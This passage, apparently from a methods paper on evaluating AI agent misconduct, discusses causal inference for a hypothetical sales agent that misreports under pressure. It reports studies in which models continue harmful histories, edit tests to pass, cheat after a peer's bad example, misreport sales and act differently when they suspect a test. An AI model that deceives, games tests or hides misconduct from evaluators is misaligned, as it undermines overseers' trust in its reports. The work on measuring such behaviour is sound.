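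Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. Some companies do not release their models' full reasoning, so the evaluator can save only the visible messages. Suppose the sales agent planned in its hidden reasoning in the first quarter to conceal the missing sales until the end of the year. An agent restored from the visible record would see the false report but not the plan, and might take the report for an honest mistake.

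An average can hide such a failure. Suppose restarting an invented run loses U, so each continuation is ordinary or prone at random. The rates at fixed pressure are still 30% and 50%, because half of all runs are prone. But if the simulation chose later pressure as usual, hard-target runs with an honest first report would misreport in 46% of continuations, compared with 32.7% in the original runs. The evaluator would notice the failure only by comparing unchanged continuations with the original runs separately for each kind of first report.

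### Planted histories

An evaluator can write the agent's history instead of restoring an earlier state. In the sales test, the evaluator would give a new agent a record in which it had already filed a false report. This takes little effort and lets the evaluator assign earlier misconduct at random.

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 written scenarios from fields such as finance and healthcare. Each scenario listed three harmful actions the agent had supposedly taken, then offered two safe and two harmful next steps. In one scenario, the agent had bought a leaked exam paper and could now tell the instructor or keep using it. The prompt was either neutral or had one added sentence telling the agent to stay consistent with the strategy in its history.

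| Model | Harmful choices, neutral prompt | Harmful choices, told to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

With the same added instruction but three safe earlier actions, no model chose harm in more than 8% of scenarios. The high rates therefore require both the harmful past and the instruction, which together come close to an order to do harm. The neutral prompt is more relevant to a misconduct test in which nobody tells the agent to be consistent. Under that prompt, the four strongest aligned models never continued the harmful course. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time, but Rodríguez Salgado did not combine the neutral prompt with a safe past, so that rate can't be attributed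 to the history. Reordering the options reduced it to 47%.

Each percentage comes from one answer per scenario, with the models' extended reasoning turned off. In a second experiment that also used three harmful actions and the added sentence, Opus 4.7 chose harm in only about 70% of scenarios, so the exact rates are less certain than the large difference between them.

A planted past can influence a model even when it is unrelated to the current choice. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked eight small open-weight models to act as a named person who had done something good, neutral or bad. The models then faced an unrelated decision, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. They were more likely to choose the most moral option after a good past than after a bad one, with differences ranging from 0.1 percentage points for OLMo 2 1B to 15.4 for Gemma 2 9B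 (95% interval 6.8 to 24.6). Good pasts generally shifted the choice more than bad ones. The effect weakened in four models when the story said someone else had done the earlier deed.

### From a planted past to a lived one

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies histories that the agents created themselves. In one task, an agent goes through ten files that another system has asked it to delete. The seventh is under a legal hold, so deleting it is a violation, although the task prompt does not state this rule. The third is either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold has been lifted, so that deleting it is allowed. The researchers choose which version of the third file the agent sees, but the agent decides what to do with it. They therefore analyse the results by intention to treat, comparing runs by the version assigned,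 regardless of what the agent did with that file.

In all 13 models, violations were more common when the third item's restriction had been lifted. The rate for Nemotron-3.5, the most affected model, rose from 5.5% to 52.9%, with 1,536 runs in each group. The rate for the least affected model rose from zero to 0.3%. The earlier deletion was correct, so an agent's history can lead to a violation without containing any misconduct.

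The researchers then took the same runs and, where an agent had acted on the third item, changed the record to show that it had skipped it and continued from the restricted item. The agents then skipped the restricted item more often too. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Edited and real histories shifted behaviour in the same direction here, which is encouraging for small edits to a real run.

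The edit was more natural for some models than for others. Qwen3.5-4B had acted on the third item in 66% of runs, so it might well have skipped it, but Qwen3.5-9B had acted on it every time. The earlier item had raised the log-probability of a violation in both models, and the edit removed nearly all of that increase.

The agent did not choose any of the acts in a wholly invented past. In the sales test, suppose the evaluator plants a false first report in the 300 honest hard-target runs and sets later pressure to low. The agent then misreports in 16.7% of those runs, the same rate as without the planted report, because the first report has no direct effect in this test. In runs where the agent really did misreport, it does so again 35.7% of the time, because more of those runs are prone to misreporting. The planted report therefore shows whether a record of one lie causes another, but not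 how often an agent that has lied will lie again.

Whether the agent treats the act as its own may also matter. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the record so that someone else had handled the third item, most of the effect disappeared in six of seven models, though this result did not hold on a new kind of task. A model that does not treat a planted lie as its own could react less than one that actually lied.

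The planted history may also be one the agent would never produce. GPT-5.5 chose no harmful action in 100 scenarios under the neutral prompt, so it is unlikely to produce a record of three harmful actions in a row. Its response to such a record matters if another model or an attacker might write one, but that response reveals little about ordinary runs. Text the model didn't write can also have too little influence. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that inserting sentences written by people or taken from other texts barely changed the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

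An agent might also notice that its history is invented. The histories in *History Anchors* are short summaries without the tool results and messages of a real run, and the experiment did not test whether models recognised them as invented. A model that recognised this might behave more carefully because it suspects a test, or less carefully because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

An evaluator can avoid forgery by having the agent produce the different pasts itself. In the sales test, the evaluator saves the run just before the first report and continues it many times. The agent reports honestly in some continuations and misreports in others, but U is the same in all of them. The evaluator then sets later pressure to low in every continuation and, for each saved point, compares those with an honest first report to those with a false one. In an ordinary hard-target run, the agent misreports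 in the first quarter in half of the continuations, then misreports in the second quarter 10% of the time whichever report it filed first. The comparison correctly shows that the first lie has no effect of its own. In a prone hard-target run, the agent is honest in the first quarter only 10% of the time, so the evaluator needs more continuations. An agent that never lies in the first quarter can't be studied this way.

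## Which assumptions hold for language-model agents, and how can the rest be checked?

G-computation, weighting and g-estimation all rely on sequential exchangeability, positivity and consistency. With software agents, an evaluator can often guarantee the first two by design. The invented calculations also relied on the assumptions that agents don't affect one another, that simulated people stay the same under every target, and that nobody misgrades a report. These additional assumptions can fail even in a fully randomised test.

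### Who or what sets the later pressure

Sequential exchangeability is easy to establish when the simulation's code sets later pressure, because the evaluator can see in the code exactly what determines that pressure. If the code uses only the target, the first report and a fresh random number, adjusting for the target and the first report is enough.

The case is weaker when another language model sets the pressure, as the supervisor does in *LH-DECEPTION*. Suppose a model plays head office in the invented sales test and reads the agent's messages as well as its figures. Prone agents write evasively, and head office reacts to the tone. Under the hard target, it applies high pressure after an honest report in 70% of ordinary runs and 90% of prone ones. After a misreport, it does so in 10% of ordinary runs and 30% of prone ones. An analyst who adjusts only for the first report would get misreport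 rates of 27.1% at low pressure and 56.1% at high pressure, for an estimated effect of 29.0 points. The true effect is still 20 points.

Adjusting for the full transcript would solve this in principle. If head office reads only the transcript, runs with identical transcripts can face different pressure only because of random sampling, unless a server irregularity affects both models. In practice, no two long transcripts are identical, so the analyst has no matching runs to compare.

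Even a coarse summary can leave too little data in each group. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) sorted simulated runs into 48 cells by length, task type and tool use. It required at least five hand-labelled successes and five hand-labelled failures in a cell to measure a grader's errors there. With 600 labels, the qualifying cells covered only 20.9% of the runs of interest, and with 4,800 labels they covered 80.5%.

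In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar problem in systems that send each query to one of several models. They consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough. For high-dimensional data such as text, they recommend double machine learning, which predicts both the treatment and the outcome with flexible models, then estimates the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained. This method can't correct for a cause that those models miss.

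Unlike doctors, evaluators can also run head office again. They can give the model the same saved transcript 50 times and count how often it chooses high pressure. That share estimates the run's probability of high pressure, which is all that inverse probability weighting requires. In the invented variant, weights calculated from the true probabilities recover the rates of 30% and 50%, even if nobody has identified evasive wording as the cause. The method fails if the model gives the same answer every time, because some weights are then infinite.

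### How much confounding would change the answer

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose an unrecorded trait raises the misreport rate by γ at either level of pressure. Among runs with the same recorded history, the trait is more common by δ under high pressure than under low. The estimated effect of pressure is then too large by

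bias = γ × δ.

In the variant with the evasive agents, γ is 40 points and δ averages 22.5 points, which gives the error of 9.0 points. An analyst wouldn't know either number, but could show how the estimate of 29.0 points changes over a range of values for both.

| Trait's effect on misreports (γ, invented data) | δ = 10 points | δ = 25 points | δ = 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 27.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 |
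| 40 points | 25.0 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

If γ is 40 points, the trait would have to be 72.5 points more common under high pressure to explain the whole estimate. The conclusion that pressure increases misreports is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The range of values has to come from outside the data under analysis. Ameur and colleagues say the same of a bound on errors that several graders share, and suggest human checks, separate experiments or a range registered in advance. For agents, the evaluator can get evidence by continuing a sample of saved runs that have the same recorded history. The variation in misreport rates across these runs shows how much unrecorded differences matter.

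An analyst can also bound the effect without assuming anything about unrecorded traits. In the same variant, 190 of the 620 hard-target runs under low pressure end in a second-quarter misreport, so the rate if all 1,000 had faced low pressure lies between 19.0% and 57.0%. The corresponding range for high pressure is 18.6% to 80.6%. The effect therefore lies between −38.4 and +61.6 percentage points. Such bounds are valid but rarely useful alone, because for a yes-or-no outcome they always include zero.

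### When a history allows only one level of pressure

If head office always applied high pressure after an honest report under the hard target, positivity would fail for the 300 honest runs. The other 700 have a misreport rate of 35.7% at low pressure, so the low-pressure rate for all 1,000 could be from 25% to 55%. A regression would still give a single figure by extrapolating from runs with a different history. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, 20% of runs lacked usable data, and the bounds on an agent's success rate were 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, but extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%.

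The simplest remedy is to program some randomness into the rule. If head office broke the rule at random in one case out of ten, about 30 of the honest hard-target runs would face low pressure, and each would represent ten such runs.

Long tests create a practical version of the problem even when a fair coin assigns treatment. Poulos points out that the number of treatment sequences grows exponentially with the number of periods. With ten periods, about 1 run in 1,000 follows any given sequence, and each of those runs gets a weight of 1,024.

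A different estimand avoids much of this difficulty. Instead of fixing the pressure, the analyst can ask what would happen if high pressure became somewhat more likely in every period. If e is the original chance of high pressure for a given history, multiplying its odds by k gives a new chance of

q = ke / (ke + 1 − e).

Under the hard target in the original sales test, doubling the odds of high pressure (k = 2) raises its probability from 80% to 88.9% after an honest report and from 20% to 33.3% after a misreport. High pressure would then occur in 50% of hard-target runs instead of 38%, and the second-quarter misreport rate would rise from 37.6% to 40.0%. Where the rule always or never assigns high pressure, e is 1 or 0 and q equals e, so the analyst doesn't need data on a pressure level that the rule never assigns.

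The weights also stay smaller. Each period multiplies a run's weight by q/e if pressure was high and by (1 − q)/(1 − e) if it was low. With a fair coin and doubled odds, these factors are 4/3 and 2/3. The last column below is 1,000 runs divided by the average squared weight, which is approximately the number of equally weighted runs that would provide the same information.

| Periods, with a fair coin in each | Runs in 1,000 that follow one given sequence | Effective number of runs when the odds are doubled |
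|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 810 |
| 5 | 31 | 590 |
| 10 | 1 | 349 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 122 |

Poulos describes a related approach, modified treatment policies, which start from the treatment each case would naturally have received and can leave it unchanged where changing it would be implausible. But he studies treatment rules specified in advance, because clinical questions often concern such protocols. Similarly, a company that plans to keep its agent under constant high pressure learns little from an estimate of the effect of doubling the odds of high pressure.

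### One word for several treatments

Consistency can fail when one label covers several treatments. "High pressure" may be such a label, because it can mean a deadline, a threat or a shortfall.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. They counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the tests or made its code pass the contradictory test. Two Claude models never cheated. Among the other three, telling the agent that it had already failed and been criticised raised cheating from 68% to 86%, but under a threat of shutdown the rate was 67%. Averaging the two kinds of pressure gives an increase of 8.5 points, which hides the difference between them. The registered analysis pooled them, and its result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The split by kind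 of pressure was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

Threats also had uneven effects in a much larger experiment. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings. When a conflict between the model's goal and its employer's had a clear effect, it almost always increased unsanctioned behaviour. The direction of the effect was less consistent for threats to the model.

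The effect of a pressure message can depend on where it appears in a conversation. In another experiment, Ozer and Nti had seven models choose repeatedly between a small reward now and a larger one later. A sentence about pressure made the models discount future rewards 2.8 times as steeply when it opened a fresh conversation, and 12.6 times as steeply when it followed an earlier round of the same questions. Ozer and Nti conclude that models treat the repetition as a request for a different answer. In a multi-period test, every pressure message after the first is a follow-up, so results from single prompts may not apply there.

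The kind of pressure an agent faces can also depend on its earlier conduct. An honest sales agent might face a larger target, while one that head office suspects of lying might face dismissal. An analyst who labelled both "high pressure" could mistake a difference between the two kinds of pressure for a difference in how honest and dishonest agents respond to the same pressure.

The evaluator can avoid this by defining each kind of pressure separately and logging the exact message. To keep the estimate from depending on one phrasing, the evaluator can draw the wording at random from a fixed list and average the effect over that list. The evaluator needs to define and log the rules of the test just as carefully. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, no model cheated in any of 280 runs, with or without pressure.

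### Agents that influence one another

So far, we have assumed that a run's potential outcomes depend only on its own pressure. This assumption fails when agents share a market or a team, because the pressure on one agent can then affect another's outcomes (statisticians call this interference).

Suppose two sales agents compete in a market. Each misreports 30% of the time if both have easy targets and 70% if both have hard ones. If only one has a hard target, it misreports 70% of the time, and its false claims take so many sales from its rival that the rival misreports 50% of the time. Comparing the two agents within mixed markets gives an effect of 20 percentage points, but moving both agents from easy to hard targets raises misreporting by 40. Agents also affected each other in *CoffeeBench*, where a roaster's position depended on its rival's reply to one message.

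Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, measured such influence directly. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents based on the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each agent had its own impossible coding task of the kind described above and was told not to discuss it. Once all three had run their tests, the scripted member posted that it had cheated and that everyone does, posted that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. The researchers assigned the scripted behaviour at random.

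| Agents | Cheated after an honest peer | Cheated with a silent peer | Cheated after a deviant peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 55.7% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0% | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models varied in ways the average doesn't show. More than 90% of the Claude agents read the message and ignored the bad example, but no GPT-5.6 Sol agent read it. In 86.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had already written code to pass the faulty test before the peer could post, so its results aren't evidence that it resists influence.

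The experiment shows that a scripted message can change whether agents cheat, but it is less clear whether ordinary agents lead one another to cheat. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything. In DeepSeek teams where another real agent had posted, 30 of the 46 agents that read a post cheated (65%), compared with 15 of the 25 that didn't (60%). That difference is small, and agents weren't randomly assigned to read posts.

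The usual remedy is to assign pressure to whole markets or teams and treat each as one unit. Ozer and colleagues resampled whole teams when they calculated their confidence intervals. With this approach, an evaluator with 300 agents in 100 teams has only 100 units, so the estimates are less precise. But ignoring shared circumstances can make equally good systems appear different. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis used whole repositories.

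### Simulated supervisors and customers

Many tests use a language model to play the people around the agent. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, show that a treatment can change which person the model plays. In their illustration, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the model may play him as a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, as a less active man. The two conversations then differ in both the person and the coach.

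Let L be the written description of the person, X the traits it leaves out, a the treatment and Y the response. An experiment with fixed people would average over the same traits under both treatments:

Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × Pr(x | L).

The simulation instead averages over traits that the model may infer from the treatment:

Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × Pr(x | a, L).

In the sales test, a hard target might lead the agent to write pushier messages, and the model playing a customer might then start playing someone used to aggressive selling. Random assignment of the target still gives the correct effect for the simulation as built, but not the effect for a fixed set of customers, which a company with real customers needs. A simulated head office has the same problem if the target changes the kind of employer the model plays.

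To detect the drift, Lin and colleagues ask about traits that the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. They ask each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that it can't affect the main outcome, then measure how far the answers differ between treatments:

distance = ½ Σ |Pr(answer | treatment 1) − Pr(answer | treatment 0)|.

An evaluator could ask the simulated customers how long they had been in business. If 60% answered "over ten years" under the hard target and 45% did under the easy one, and everyone else gave the same alternative answer, the distance would be 15 points. Chance produces some distance in any finite sample, so the evaluator should compare the observed distance with those found after randomly shuffling the target labels.

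Lin and colleagues found substantial drift in opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films, though two small, older models showed little in the film test. To reduce the drift, they added traits to the description and repeated the experiment. Adding general facts such as income and marital status sometimes increased the drift. Adding traits closely related to the treatment and outcome usually reduced it, but GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved in the conversations. For a simulated head office, the useful details to fix before the run would be its policy on missed targets and its attitude to false reports.

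### A grader that errs differently under pressure

The invented test checks each report against the ledger, so grading is exact. If a language model grades the reports instead, it will miss some misreports and flag some honest ones. With a true rate r, a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the observed rate is

sr + f(1 − r).

When s and f are the same under both targets, the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by s − f, so grading errors shrink it. When s or f differs between the targets, the result is less predictable.

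| Grader's errors (invented) | Hard target, observed | Easy target, observed | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 34.0% | +3.6 points |
| Detects 90%, false alarms 5%, under both targets | 37.0% | 33.9% | +3.1 points |
| The same, but false alarms 10% under the hard target | 40.1% | 33.9% | +6.2 points |
| The same as the second row, but detects 80% under the hard target | 33.2% | 33.9% | −0.7 points |

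Such differences are plausible. Jiang and Tang used a model to score how far agents rationalised breaking rules, based partly on explicit mentions of high stakes or limited time. Adding a deadline to the prompt makes such mentions more likely, so the score could rise even if the agent rationalised no more than before. The length of a run may matter too. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They didn't repeat that analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop.

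*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a grader's error rates from human-labelled cases, then correcting the observed rate to (observed rate − f)/(s − f), where s is the grader's true-positive rate and f is its false-positive rate. Applying one pair of error rates to every group is risky. When Ameur and colleagues did this in a simulated comparison of four agents, the results were off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Having people check a random sample of each agent's runs kept the average error below 0.3 points. Frauen and colleagues explain that grading more runs with a biased grader makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

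In the sales test, the evaluator would check a random sample of runs under each target and subtract the grader's average error for that target. For the third row of the table, this lowers the hard-target rate by 2.5 points and raises the easy-target rate by 0.1, which restores the 3.6-point effect. But with 200 checked runs per target, the hard-target correction alone has a standard error of about 2 points, so detecting a small effect would require checking many more runs.

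The sample has to include reports that the grader passed as honest, since missed misreports are among them. When a model labels the treatment, for instance by judging from a transcript whether pressure was high, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) similarly recommends checking both flagged and unflagged cases in every subgroup, without showing the checker the outcome. Human checkers also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that error rates estimated from imperfect human labels measure agreement with the labeller, not with the truth. Checking reports automatically, against the ledger or by running the tests in a coding task, avoids most of these difficulties.

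### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested, and extreme pressure could itself reveal the test. Ozer and Nti suggest this as one explanation for why the shutdown threat had no effect, but their coders could not reliably tell when an agent had recognized the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether models' recognition of being tested varies with pressure. In the Claude 4.5 models, which mentioned being tested more often than the other models they analysed, threats and goal conflicts at most doubled or halved the odds of such a mention. Doubling the odds would raise a rate of 20% to 33%, enough to distort a comparison between pressure levels. They had expected a larger effect, since the scenarios often discussed threats and conflicts at length. They found no strong evidence on whether recognition changed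 the models' behaviour.

*CheatBench* (2026) reports cheating in 74.6% of runs where the agent expressed suspicion of a test and 62.3% of runs where it didn't. An obvious opportunity to cheat could prompt both the suspicion and the cheating, so this difference doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating. Deleting the runs in which the agent mentions a test would bring back post-treatment bias.

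Recognition is also hard to measure. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found explicit mentions of it extremely rare, but cautioned that models may be aware without writing it down. Asking the agent directly can influence its answer. When *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instructed four models to say whether they were in an evaluation, the transcripts showed that the instruction itself served as a sign of one.

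An evaluator can ask the agent whether it suspects a test in a saved copy of the run, so that the question doesn't affect the original, but the answer may still overstate the agent's suspicion. A better check is to randomise how much the scenario looks like a test, separately from the pressure, for example by giving half the runs under each target more realistic company records. If the effect of the hard target differs between the realistic and artificial versions, that is evidence that the result depends on how the test looks, and the evaluator should not expect the same effect in a real company.
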